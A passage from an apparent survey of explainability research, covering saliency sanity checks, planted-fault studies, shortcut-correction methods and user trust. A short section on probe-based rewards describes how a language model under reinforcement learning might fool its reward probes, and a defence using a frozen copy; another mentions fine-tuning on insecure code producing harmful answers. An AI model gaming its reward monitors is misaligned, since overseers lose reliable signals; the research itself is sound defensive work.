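Heatmaps cannot reveal a network's faults if they would look the same for any network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested for this in two ways. First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the top, and compared the heatmaps before and after. Second, they trained a new network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of the labels. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, so its heatmaps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

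Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test, because their heatmaps changed when the researchers randomised the network's layers. Guided backpropagation, which computes a gradient but discards negative values as it works back through the network, failed. Its heatmaps stayed the same however many layers were randomised, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without any training. Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients as a blank image is gradually changed into the real one, gave a mixed result. The pattern of positive and negative scores changed completely, but the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised, so a developer judging by eye might not realise that the network was broken.

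The results depend partly on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these pictures, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, produced different maps for an untrained network, and so passed the sanity check. But *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) again found that its heatmaps did not depend on the upper layers of a network trained on ImageNet, and neither did those from Zeiler and Fergus's backward method or one version of LRP.

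These failures do not overturn the earlier diagnoses. Zeiler and Fergus changed the first layer after looking at the lowest two layers, whose activations do not depend on the layers above them. Lapuschkin and colleagues tested theirs by changing the tags and the padding, and the outputs changed. The failures matter more for faults that such methods may have missed.

### Planted faults

Researchers rarely know all of a network's faults, so they plant some and check whether explanations reveal them. In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on images that showed every bird against the sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. The network was 97% accurate on backgrounds without animals, so it had learned to rely on the background. The attribution methods they tested highlighted the background too.

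The same methods did not reveal wrong labels. The researchers swapped the labels of 10% of the training photographs, then compared the heatmaps for these photographs with those from a network trained on the right labels. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99, where 1 means identical, so a developer could not have picked out the mislabelled photographs from their heatmaps.

In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025) planted a fault in a network trained to recognise emotions in recorded speech by adding a cough to every "happy" recording and to no others. The AUC for "happy", which is the chance that the network ranks a random happy recording above a random non-happy one, rose from 0.761 to 0.943. Anyone who saw only these figures would think the network had greatly improved.

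To explain an output, the researchers used a method similar to LIME. They silenced tenth-of-a-second segments of the recording instead of greying out patches of an image, and fitted a collection of decision trees instead of a linear model. The segments that most affected the trees' predictions were usually the coughs. The AUC for locating coughs averaged 0.92, meaning that a segment with a cough had, on average, a 92% chance of receiving a higher score than one without.

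Bolaños and colleagues concluded that these explanations would expose the problem to a developer who did not know about it. This is plausible, since a cough is easy to hear and occurs in every happy recording, but they did not test it on people. They also found that a deletion test was a poor way to choose an explanation method. For a network that counted drum beats, SHAP, which divides the output among parts of the input by a rule from game theory, scored best on the deletion test but was the worst method at locating the beats.

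### Whether people notice the fault

The 2020 study by Adebayo and colleagues also tested people. They asked 54 participants to act as quality testers for a company selling networks that identify dog breeds. Participants saw photographs, the network's answers and heatmaps, then rated how likely they were to recommend the network, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The heatmaps came from plain gradients, integrated gradients or SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients for several noisy copies of an image. The median ratings were:

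| Network | Gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Shortcut | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Wrong labels in training | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants rejected the network with wrong labels most firmly, but mainly because they could see that its answers were wrong. They were less sure about the network that used a shortcut. Most said that its heatmaps did not highlight the expected part of the image, yet some still recommended it. This is a serious weakness, because explanations are most needed when a network's answers look right. The participants may have relied on the answers because they knew something about dogs, whereas people without medical training could not judge a network's answers about medical scans.

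The participants in the husky experiment described earlier were much better at spotting a shortcut, but snow was a familiar cue and they saw a wolf misclassified because its image had no snow. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested a harder case, in which the developer does not know what to look for. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the images of one class. To check that a network relied on the cue, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as faulty if more than 85% of these images moved to the cue's class, and as normal only if fewer than 10% moved for every cue.

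When the test image contained a tag, heatmaps from both faulty and normal networks usually highlighted it. The researchers compared the heatmaps with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. For heatmaps of dog photographs made with plain gradients, the similarity was 0.71 for the faulty network and 0.76 for the normal one, so a developer who saw a highlighted tag could easily have mistaken a normal network for a faulty one. With blurred backgrounds, the heatmaps did not reliably reveal the shortcut even to someone looking for it.

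A heatmap cannot highlight a tag if the test images contain none. The faulty network's heatmaps differed from the normal network's on such images, but a developer would not usually have a fault-free copy to compare it with, and the difference would not suggest that a tag was the cause.

The researchers then asked 200 people to rate dog-breed networks on the same five-point scale. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Some learned in advance which shortcuts might be present, and others did not. A control group saw only the network's answers, and the rest also saw one of these explanations:

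- SmoothGrad heatmaps.
- Concept scores from a method called TCAV, which measures how strongly an answer depends on a concept that the user has defined, such as stripes.
- The training images with the most influence on the answer. The method estimates how the error on a test image would change if a training image were missing, without retraining the network.

The median ratings were:

| Explanation | Normal network, not told | Faulty network, not told | Normal network, told | Faulty network, told |
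|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Among people who had not been told about shortcuts, explanations lowered the median rating of the faulty network from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. The only group that clearly rejected the network knew about the possible shortcuts and saw concept scores. Their success is the least surprising result, because a developer can ask for a concept score only after thinking of the concept.

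In this experiment, people who saw influential training images gave normal and faulty networks the same median rating. Mucsányi and colleagues argue, however, that such images suggest more useful repairs than a network's parameters do, since a developer can relabel, remove or add images.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is a more optimistic reply. It introduces a measure for comparing different kinds of explanation when the shortcut is unknown, and according to its subtitle, some "may be effective". Such a measure can show that explanations carry information about a shortcut, but people must still recognise the shortcut from them, which was the harder part in both experiments by Adebayo and colleagues.

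### Faults in a few cases

Tests with planted faults often make finding the fault easier than it would be in practice, because people see only examples that contain it. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (Idahl, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) called for a shared collection of faulty networks that would avoid this, with faults that a network would learn and that could plausibly occur in real data. In an earlier experiment, researchers had inserted the word "text" at random places in positive sentences and "video" in negative ones, which made the sentences ungrammatical. A person could spot such a fault by reading the data, without any explanation of the network.

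Idahl and colleagues suggested a subtler fault for a language network that judges whether sentences from film reviews are positive. They removed every negative sentence containing the word "movie" from the data, so every remaining sentence with that word was positive. On test sentences that contained "movie", the network's accuracy fell to 47.5%, about the same as guessing. But fewer than 3.3% of the sentences contained the word, so the fault could lower overall accuracy by at most about three percentage points.

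The fault is obvious, but only in explanations of sentences that contain "movie". A developer who reads 20 explanations chosen at random has about a 49% chance of seeing the fault at all (1 − 0.967²⁰ ≈ 0.49), and seeing it once is not enough to establish a pattern. Idahl and colleagues therefore argued that a benchmark should measure how quickly people find a fault as well as whether they find it. They thought that grouping explanations, as SpRAy does, was a promising way to speed up the search.

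Their proposal also separates several tasks that researchers tend to treat as one: saying what is wrong with a network, choosing the sound network from a pair, improving a faulty network, and finding bad training examples. A person who succeeds at one may fail at another. In the 2020 experiment, for instance, many participants noticed that the heatmaps looked wrong but did not reject the network.

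### Professionals who trust their tools too much

Developers can also find explanations persuasive without understanding them. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Harmanpreet Kaur, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and colleagues studied how data scientists use two popular tools, SHAP and InterpretML. InterpretML builds models that add up a separate effect for each input, so a person can plot each effect as a curve.

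*Why asking an AI to explain itself can make things worse* (MIT Technology Review, 2020) describes a study in which researchers gave 11 AI professionals at Microsoft a model trained on income data from the 1994 US census, along with tools that explained the model using charts. The tools sometimes helped them notice missing values. More often, the participants misread the charts or trusted them too much, and some could not say what a chart showed. The charts made them more willing to deploy the model even when they felt something was wrong. This happened even when the researchers had manipulated the explanations to make no sense.

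A survey of about 200 machine-learning professionals found similar confusion. Many admitted that they did not understand the mathematics behind the charts but were still willing to use them to decide whether to deploy a model. Kaur was particularly surprised that people invented stories to justify oddities in the data.

The participants worked with tables of numbers, which are simpler than the images and sounds that deep networks usually process, so the results may not apply exactly to those networks. But nothing suggests that heatmaps are harder to misread than charts. The participants could also have treated the stories they invented about oddities as hypotheses and tested them, as Lapuschkin and colleagues tested theirs, by changing the suspicious value and running the model again.

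## How explanations are turned into more accurate networks

Developers can repair some faults by redesigning a layer, as Zeiler and Fergus did, or by adding training images, as Selvaraju and colleagues did with photographs of female doctors and male nurses. But most faults do not indicate which layer to redesign, and a hospital whose network relies on the colours of one scanner may have no other images to add. Researchers have therefore developed methods that use the explanation itself to correct the network. Some penalise the network for relying on the wrong cue, some delete the cue from its activations, and others change the training data.

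Gupta and Narayanan (2024), in *A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement*, found that most attempts to improve vision networks with human-understandable concepts aimed to make the networks easier to interpret, and fewer aimed to make them generalise better.

### Penalising attribution on irrelevant regions

Right for the Right Reasons, which Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez published in 2017, needs an expert to mark the relevant part of each training image. Training then penalises the network whenever pixels outside that part affect its output. With two classes, the network minimises:

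loss = classification error + λ Σᵢ *m*ᵢ · (∂(log *p*₀ + log *p*₁)/∂*x*ᵢ)²

Here *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the probabilities that the network gives to the two classes, and *x*ᵢ is the brightness of pixel *i*. The value *m*ᵢ is 1 outside the marked region and 0 inside it, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. If the expert marks the wolf in each photograph, a network that relies on snow has large gradients on the snow pixels, which increase the penalty.

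A network can reduce its penalty by making less confident predictions, without relying any less on the snow. The derivative in the penalty equals (*p*₀ − *p*₁) · ∂*z*/∂*x*ᵢ, where *z* is the network's score for class 1 minus its score for class 0. The factor *p*₀ − *p*₁ has a magnitude of 0.8 when the network assigns one class a probability of 90%, and it is 0 when the network assigns each class 50%.

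*Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) tested this method and several others that use marked regions. The first experiment used artificial images containing either one cross or two. The position of a small box in a bottom corner indicated the correct answer in all 500 training images, but the wrong answer in the test images. An ordinary network relied on the box and ranked every pair of one-cross and two-cross test images in the wrong order, giving an AUC of 0. Right for the Right Reasons stopped the network from depending on the box, although training was unstable and the method never reached the best scores. On these images, networks whose heatmaps matched the crosses better also generalised better.

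The researchers then used chest X-rays. For one task, detecting an enlarged heart, they combined two hospital collections so that 90% of the sick patients in training came from one collection and 90% of those in the test set came from the other. For the other task, detecting pneumonia, they did the same with the direction from which the X-ray was taken. They compared Right for the Right Reasons with three alternatives:

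- GradMask penalises gradients outside the marked region too, but uses the difference between the two class scores.
- Activation difference shuffles the pixels outside the region and penalises any change this makes to the network's activations.
- Shuffled background simply trains the network on the shuffled images.

In the table, "overlap" is the area shared by the marked region and the most highlighted pixels, divided by the total area the two cover. The heatmaps come from plain gradients, and each number is an average over ten training runs.

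| Training method | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Right for the Right Reasons | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Activation difference | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Shuffled background | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |

Right for the Right Reasons improved neither the heart network nor its heatmaps, and made almost no difference for pneumonia. GradMask gave the pneumonia network the best heatmaps, but the network still did no better than guessing. The most accurate pneumonia network had slightly worse heatmaps than the ordinary one. Across all the X-ray experiments, Viviano and colleagues found no reliable relationship between overlap and accuracy.

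Some corrections also reduced performance when there was no shortcut to correct. On heart X-rays without the link between hospital and disease, activation difference lowered the AUC from 0.93 to 0.63, while GradMask left it about the same (0.94). A developer who applies such a penalty as a precaution may lose accuracy.

### Why a network can look right without being better

A heatmap shows where a network gets its information, but not what the information is. Two X-ray machines may produce different contrast over the whole image, including the heart. If a network recognises the machine from the contrast of the heart, its heatmap will highlight the heart, as a doctor would expect, but the network will still fail at another hospital. Viviano and colleagues suggested that the cause of poor generalisation may not always have a location in the image. When it has none, restricting the network to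 a marked region cannot exclude it.

Penalising a gradient can also hide a network's reliance on a cue without removing it. The gradient measures the effect of very small changes. If a network responds to a copyright tag so strongly that darkening one of the tag's pixels makes no difference, the gradient there is close to zero, even though removing the whole tag would change the answer. Training can satisfy the penalty by producing this flat response.

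Conversely, a sound network can have a bad-looking heatmap. A convolutional network applies the same filters at every position, so a filter that has learned a useful pattern inside the lungs will also respond to similar patterns in the shoulder, and the heatmap will highlight both. Viviano and colleagues thought this was a likely reason their corrected networks still showed attribution outside the marked regions.

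They used small datasets and large, deliberately created shifts, and cautioned against concluding that no relationship exists elsewhere. The heart experiment was also a crude test of expert knowledge, because its "marked region" was only a circle that cut off the edges of the X-ray. In the pneumonia experiment, though, the regions were boxes around the signs of disease, and the mismatch was just as clear. A developer who has corrected a network's heatmaps should therefore test the network on data without the shortcut before concluding that the correction worked.

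### Removing a shortcut from the activations

Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC) does not need the shortcut to have a location, so it can deal with a colour cast over a whole image. It came from *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, the paper that adapted SpRAy, the method for grouping heatmaps, to larger collections. Delzer and Bender describe its projective version, P-ClArC, which works as follows:

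1. Choose one class and sort its images into those with the shortcut (*q* = 1) and those without it (*q* = 0).
2. Record the activations *a* of one layer for all these images.
3. Compute the direction *v* = cov(*a*, *q*) / var(*q*). Since *q* is always 0 or 1, this is the average activation with the shortcut minus the average without it. Scale *v* to length 1.
4. Compute *z*, the average activation of the images without the shortcut.
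5. Add a layer to the network that replaces every activation *a* with *a* − *v*(*v* · *a*) + *v*(*v* · *z*).

Suppose the layer has only two units and the shortcut affects only the first, so *v* = (1, 0). If *z* = (1, 3), the new layer turns an activation of (5, 2) into (1, 2). The first number is now 1 for every image, so the later layers can't use it to distinguish images, while the second is unchanged. Step 1 uses a single class because otherwise *v* would also contain the difference between a wolf and a husky.

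In a real network, the shortcut's direction may overlap with those of other features. If "snow" and "thick fur" point in partly the same direction, removing one removes some of the other. P-ClArC also changes the activations for every class, so removing snow as a shortcut for wolves removes reasonable evidence for a ski slope.

A later version, RR-ClArC, leaves the activations alone and adds a penalty during further training:

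loss = classification error + λ(∇ₐ[*m* · *f*(*a*)] · *v*)²

In this formula, *f*(*a*) contains the network's scores for all the classes and *m* contains a weight for each class. The penalty measures how much the weighted scores change when the activation moves along *v*. A developer can set a class's weight to zero to let the network keep using the cue for that class. The penalty applies the idea of Right for the Right Reasons to a direction instead of a region.

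### Relabelling counterfactuals

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) changes the training data. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, give this procedure:

1. For each image, use an image generator to make a counterfactual that the network assigns to another class.
2. Show the original and the counterfactual to a teacher, who decides whether the object's class has really changed.
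3. If it has not, add the counterfactual to the training data with the original label.
4. Retrain the network on the enlarged dataset.
5. Measure the feedback accuracy, which is the share of new counterfactuals whose change of class the teacher accepts. Repeat the procedure if necessary and keep the network with the highest feedback accuracy.

If a network recognises wolves by snow, the easiest way to change its answer for a husky on grass to "wolf" is to add snow to the picture. The teacher sees that the animal is still a husky, and the edited picture is added to the training data, which lacked huskies on snow. After enough such pictures, snow no longer predicts the label. The teacher does not have to know about the shortcut in advance, and nobody has to sort the images by whether they contain snow.

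This works even when the training data contains no huskies on snow. ClArC, by contrast, can compute a direction only if at least one class has images both with and without the shortcut, and methods that give rare groups more weight cannot do so for a group with no images.

CFKD's accuracy gains depend heavily on the image generator. On tissue samples from the Camelyon17 collection, Bender and colleagues raised average group accuracy from 55.3% to 78.7% with SCE, a generator that some of them had developed. With three older generators, accuracy stayed at 55.3% or fell, in one case to 48.4%. Some generators alter only features that occupy few pixels, or fail to find a counterfactual, which leaves nothing useful to relabel.

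### Comparing the corrections

Delzer and Bender compared CFKD and the two versions of ClArC with two methods that do not use explanations, Group DRO and deep feature reweighting (DFR). Group DRO, developed by Sagawa and colleagues, gives more weight in training to the groups with the highest error. DFR retrains only the last layer, using equal numbers of images from each group. The study did not include Right for the Right Reasons.

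They used five image collections, each with two classes and one shortcut:

- Squares: artificial images in which the brightness of a small square determines the class and the brightness of the background is the shortcut.
- Smiling: celebrity faces, with a watermark that is usually darker when the person smiles.
- Blond: celebrity faces, with gender as the shortcut for hair colour.
- Camelyon17: tissue with or without breast cancer, with a colour cast that depends on the hospital.
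- Follicles: ovarian follicles at two stages of growth, with size as the shortcut.

The researchers limited every dataset except Follicles to 1,000 images, 800 for training and 200 for validation, and made a symmetric and an asymmetric version of each. In the symmetric version, the shortcut appeared in 98% of one class and 2% of the other, which left two minority groups, each with eight training and two validation images. In the asymmetric version, one class was split evenly and the other 98 to 2, which left one minority group. Follicles kept its natural mixture of 1,507 images, in which the smallest group made up 7.8%.

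Delzer and Bender chose severe conditions because medical data is often scarce and comes from few sources. Before correction, the network for symmetric Squares was right on 97.5% of validation images. On balanced test images, its average group accuracy was 51.1% and its worst-group accuracy was 1.8%.

The table gives average group accuracy on test images when the researchers supplied correct group labels to every method that needed them. The last row averages the nine settings.

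| Setting | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | **94.5** | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | **92.4** | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | **79.6** | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | **86.6** | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | **79.1** | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
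| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | **87.2** | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | **81.3** | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | **81.8** |
| Follicles | 72.5 | **83.9** | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |
| Average | 64.7 | **84.1** | 78.9 | 75.2 | 71.3 | 68.8 |

CFKD came first in six of the nine settings and second in two. On symmetric Squares, it raised worst-group accuracy from 1.8% to 88.3%. On asymmetric Camelyon17, it brought no improvement on average, and worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender inspected the counterfactuals for this setting but could not find the problem, partly because only a pathologist could tell whether a changed tissue sample still showed cancer.

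DFR did poorly because it retrained the last layer on 32 images that the network had usually memorised already, which left hardly any error to learn from. Its inventors recommend using images that the network was not trained on, but Delzer and Bender had no spare images. On Follicles, where DFR had 93 images from each group, it came second. The advantage of the explanation-based methods might therefore be smaller with more data.

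### Finding the labels and choosing the network

All the methods except CFKD need labels showing which images contain the shortcut. When Delzer and Bender used SpRAy to produce these labels, they were nearly perfect for Squares, but in four of the nine settings they were not good enough to use. In symmetric Smiling, SpRAy put 30 images into one of the minority groups, and only 20% of them belonged there. For Blond, it tended to group the faces by background colour instead of gender. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so the researchers usually drew the groups by hand on a plot, and they already knew which shortcut they were looking for.

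Poor labels made some corrections much less effective. On Follicles, RR-ClArC reached 79.8% with correct labels but only 68.8% with SpRAy's labels, which is worse than no correction. P-ClArC was less sensitive to label quality and improved average group accuracy in all five settings where SpRAy's labels were usable.

The small validation set also made it hard to choose each method's settings, such as the layer from which to remove the shortcut. Developers pick the settings that do best on validation images, but these can easily come out best by luck when a minority group has only two images. Classifying one more of them correctly raises that group's accuracy by 50 percentage points and the average over four groups by 12.5. For asymmetric Blond, P-ClArC did best on the validation images when applied at the first layer, although the sixth gave the best test results. The problem was worst for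 RR-ClArC, because it has many settings and small changes to them had large effects.

These difficulties limit how much explanations improve networks in practice. Developers with few images need the corrections most, but they are also the least able to label the shortcut or tell which corrected network is best.

### Who taught the winning method

CFKD avoids group labels, but its teacher has to be right about every counterfactual. Delzer and Bender used a second network, an "oracle", as the teacher instead of a human. They trained it on a version of the data with equal numbers of images in all four groups, and therefore without the shortcut. Anyone who had such a network could use it in place of the faulty one.

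Using an oracle in place of an expert is a reasonable way to run large experiments, but it doesn't show how well an expert would do. Bender and colleagues generated four counterfactuals for each image, so a person would have had to judge about 4,000 pictures in most settings, some with barely visible changes. They argued that their comparison put CFKD at a disadvantage because the other methods received perfect group labels. But those labels only describe existing images, while the oracle adds knowledge from data that the other methods didn't use.

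Most experiments in the 2025 paper also used an oracle. The researchers tested a human teacher only on Squares, with a weaker shortcut. The teacher just had to see whether a small square was bright or dark. The human's answers improved the network, though less than the oracle's did. When a teacher accepted and rejected counterfactuals at random, the network did no better than chance, so the gain came from the teacher's knowledge, not just from having more images.

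The two papers are not independent. Bender helped invent CFKD, and he and Delzer both co-wrote the 2025 paper. All five CFKD scores in that paper's main comparison reappear unchanged in the 2026 study, as the results for Follicles and the four symmetric settings. The new evidence therefore comes from the asymmetric settings, where CFKD came first twice, second once, and made no difference once. The researchers also corrected only one starting network in each setting, so differences of a point or two between methods may be due to chance.

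The results are good evidence that counterfactuals can repair a network when the teacher is reliable, but weaker evidence that a hospital could do the same with its own staff. CFKD may also help larger networks less. It raised average group accuracy on Camelyon17 by 23.4 points for a small network trained from scratch, but only from 70.6% to 75.2% when Bender and colleagues started from UNI, a model pretrained on a large collection of tissue images.

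### Cleaning the images before training

A corrected network may learn the same shortcut again the next time somebody trains it on the old data. Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, therefore remove the shortcut from the images. Their method, DictXAI, resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it breaks down the image itself instead of the network's activations. It describes an image *x* as a weighted sum of fixed visual elements *d*ⱼ, such as short pen strokes, by finding the weights αⱼ that minimise:

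½‖Σⱼ αⱼ*d*ⱼ − *x*‖² + λ Σⱼ |αⱼ|

The second term pushes most weights to zero, as in a sparse autoencoder. An attribution method then scores the elements, and the developer can subtract those that make up the shortcut.

The researchers tested this on handwritten digits. They added a watermark to every 6 in the training set, removed the elements that overlapped most with it in the attributions, and trained a new network on the cleaned images. In the test set, watermarks appeared equally often on all digits. With three kinds of watermark, the new networks came within 0.7, 0.0 and 0.2 percentage points of the accuracy of networks trained on images that never had a watermark. Removing pixels or square patches worked less well, partly because it left grey areas with sharp edges, which can become a new cue for the digit 6.

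These are best-case figures. The program used a mask marking the watermark's exact location, so the experiment did not test whether a person would have found it. Schnake and colleagues also tried removing different numbers of elements, and the figures are for whichever number gave the highest test accuracy. Finally, a watermark on a digit is much easier to separate from its surroundings than a colour cast on tissue.

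### Rewarding a language model with its own features

Language models generate made-up facts, and checking their answers during training is expensive. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to make the checking cheaper. They worked with Google's open 12-billion-parameter model Gemma 3 and about 20,000 questions designed to produce long factual answers.

First, a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked out the checkable claims in Gemma's answers and searched the web to label each one as supported or not. The researchers then trained two probes on Gemma's activations, one to locate claims and the other to estimate whether a claim was invented. On claims that Gemini had located, the second probe had an AUC of 0.94. Gemma's activations therefore contained a good deal of information about which of its statements were false.

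Training then went through these steps:

1. Gemma writes an answer, and the probes flag claims that are probably invented.
2. For each flagged claim, Gemma chooses whether to keep, retract or correct it, and writes the retraction or correction.
3. Another pair of probes, which learned from Gemini's grades, estimates whether the retraction or correction has dealt with the error.
4. The reward is this estimate multiplied by scores for readability and staying on topic, which the original Gemma gives.
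5. Reinforcement learning changes Gemma's weights to increase the reward.

A model trained this way might learn to fool the probes by changing its activations instead of its answers. To prevent this, Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it read the new model's text. The new model could then raise its reward only by changing what it wrote. It might still find wording that misleads the probes, and the researchers said longer training could make this more likely.

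Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800. Using Gemini with web search would have cost an estimated $344,000, about 90 times as much.

The complete system produced 58% fewer invented claims than the original Gemma. Of these 58 percentage points, 10 came from the trained model inventing fewer claims in the first place and 13 from resolving invented claims directly. The other 35 came from inserting the corrections into the answer while Gemma was still generating it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. The system also generated 32 versions of each correction and used the probes to select one.

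Training with the probes accounts for only part of this reduction. The original Gemma, with the same monitoring and inserted corrections but no new training, achieved a reduction of roughly 31%. Part of the effect may also be caution, since answers with inserted corrections averaged about 59 checkable claims instead of 64. Without insertions, the trained model made as many claims as before.

The system's probes caught only 56% of the invented claims. Of the claims they caught, the system corrected 22%, properly retracted 36% and mishandled 42%. Gemini provided the labels for the probes and also judged the final answers, so a false claim that Gemini consistently accepts would count as a success. The researchers checked samples by hand to reduce this risk. The trained model scored about the same as the original on standard tests of other abilities. The largest drop was from 69.2% to 67.2% on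 MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

The researchers generated 256 possible corrections for each error and selected one using either the probes or Gemma's own ratings of the corrections from 1 to 10. The probes' selections succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often. The activations held information that was missing from Gemma's ratings. The method uses a tool for explaining networks as an automatic grader, so no person has to read the probes' output.

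### Removing concepts during fine-tuning

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced in 2025, gives a person a larger role. It addresses the problem that fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a language model to a task, may teach the model more than the developer intended. For example, models fine-tuned to write insecure code have gone on to give harmful answers to unrelated questions.

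The researchers look for directions in the model's activations, using a sparse autoencoder or principal component analysis, a simpler statistical method. They examine texts that strongly activate each direction and select the directions that represent unwanted concepts. During fine-tuning they remove these directions from the activations, replacing *a* with *a* − *v*(*v* · *a*) for a single direction *v* of length 1. P-ClArC uses nearly the same operation, but here it is applied during training, so the model has to learn the task without the concept. In the insecure-code experiment, the method reduced harmful answers by a factor of about ten without making the model worse at its training task. The researchers did not have to change the training data or know which questions would later produce harmful answers.

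Such results do not show that sparse autoencoders are the best tool for finding the directions. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared classifiers that used their features with ordinary probes on raw activations. The tests covered difficult conditions in which readable features ought to help, including scarce data, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. The autoencoder features did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods did not consistently improve performance. They also seemed promising for detecting shortcuts, though simpler methods gave similar results.

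*AxBench*, a benchmark from the same year, compared ways to detect concepts in two sizes of Gemma 2 and to make the models write about them. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task. Taking the difference between average activations with and without a concept, as ClArC does, was among the best ways to detect it. Putting an instruction in the prompt worked better for changing what the models wrote than any method that altered the activations. A developer who can already name the fault and collect examples of it has little reason to begin with a sparse autoencoder. It may have an advantage in suggesting concepts that nobody has thought to label, which these comparisons tested much less.

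## Why explanations change how much users trust a system

Developers use explanations to change a network. For a user, an explanation leaves the network as it was and changes only what she believes about it. Suppose a bank's network predicts that an applicant will not repay a loan, and the explanation names three missed payments. This can raise trust in four ways:

- The loan officer learns how the network behaves, so she can predict when it will be right.
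- She agrees that missed payments are a good reason to refuse a loan.
- The applicant, who also reads the explanation, feels that the bank has treated him fairly.
- Either of them takes the mere presence of a reason as a sign that the system is competent.

### Warranted and unwarranted trust

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović et al., 2020) defines trusting a system as believing that it will keep to some "contract" and accepting that one may suffer if it does not. The contract can be any behaviour the user counts on, such as giving correct answers or not discriminating by race. A system is trustworthy if it can keep the contract. Trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it, and otherwise unwarranted.

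A user who trusts a network because its app looks good would trust it just as much if the network became worse, so her trust is unwarranted. This is true even if attractive apps contain better networks on average, as they may, because a well-funded company may build both a good network and an attractive app. Her trust may still be calibrated, meaning that it matches what the system can do, if the network happens to be excellent.

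The definition leads to a test:

1. Measure how much people trust the system.
2. Make the system better or worse, for example by handicapping it or replacing it with one that is always right.
3. Measure trust again. The more it has changed, the more of it was warranted.

Distrust can also be warranted. Jacovi and colleagues consider an explanation successful if it leads users to distrust a system that cannot do what it is expected to do.

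They distinguish two sources of warranted trust. Intrinsic trust comes from the system's reasoning, as when a patient trusts a doctor who cites respected studies. Extrinsic trust comes from the system's record, as when a patient trusts a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses. A record justifies trust only if its cases resemble the ones the user will bring. The newsgroup classifier described earlier had an excellent record on held-out posts but did little better than chance on web pages.

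### Predicting the system and agreeing with its reasons

Jacovi and colleagues imagine a network that is right only half the time on a yes-or-no task. A user then learns from an explanation that the network is usually right about some kinds of case and usually wrong about others. The network is no more accurate than before, but the user can now rely on it for the cases it handles well. Being able to predict a system in this way gives users good grounds for trust, because they trust it more when its answer is more likely to be right and less when it is not.

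A user's agreement with the system's reasons is a less dependable basis for trust, because it justifies trust only if the explanation is faithful and the user understands what good reasoning looks like. A layperson can follow every step of a small decision tree for an expert task without knowing whether the steps make sense.

People also judge a system's accuracy by whether its explanations agree with their own reasoning. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) reports an image-classification experiment in which participants underestimated how accurate the system had been on images they had watched it classify when its explanations made less sense to them. Their suspicion may have been reasonable, since a strange reason may be a shortcut that will fail on new images, such as recognizing wolves by the snow behind them. But users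 would also lose trust in a network that used a sound but unfamiliar cue.

### Feeling fairly treated

According to procedural justice theory, people can be satisfied with a bad outcome if they consider the procedure just. Kizilcec (2016), in *How Much Information?*, tested whether explaining an algorithm has this effect. The participants were 103 learners on an online course who graded one another's essays. Each learner received a grade with one of three amounts of information, chosen at random:

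- Low transparency: one sentence saying that the grade came from the learner's peers.
- Medium transparency: a description of how a statistical procedure had adjusted the grade for harsh, easy and inaccurate graders.
- High transparency: the same description, plus the peers' original grades and the adjustments to them.

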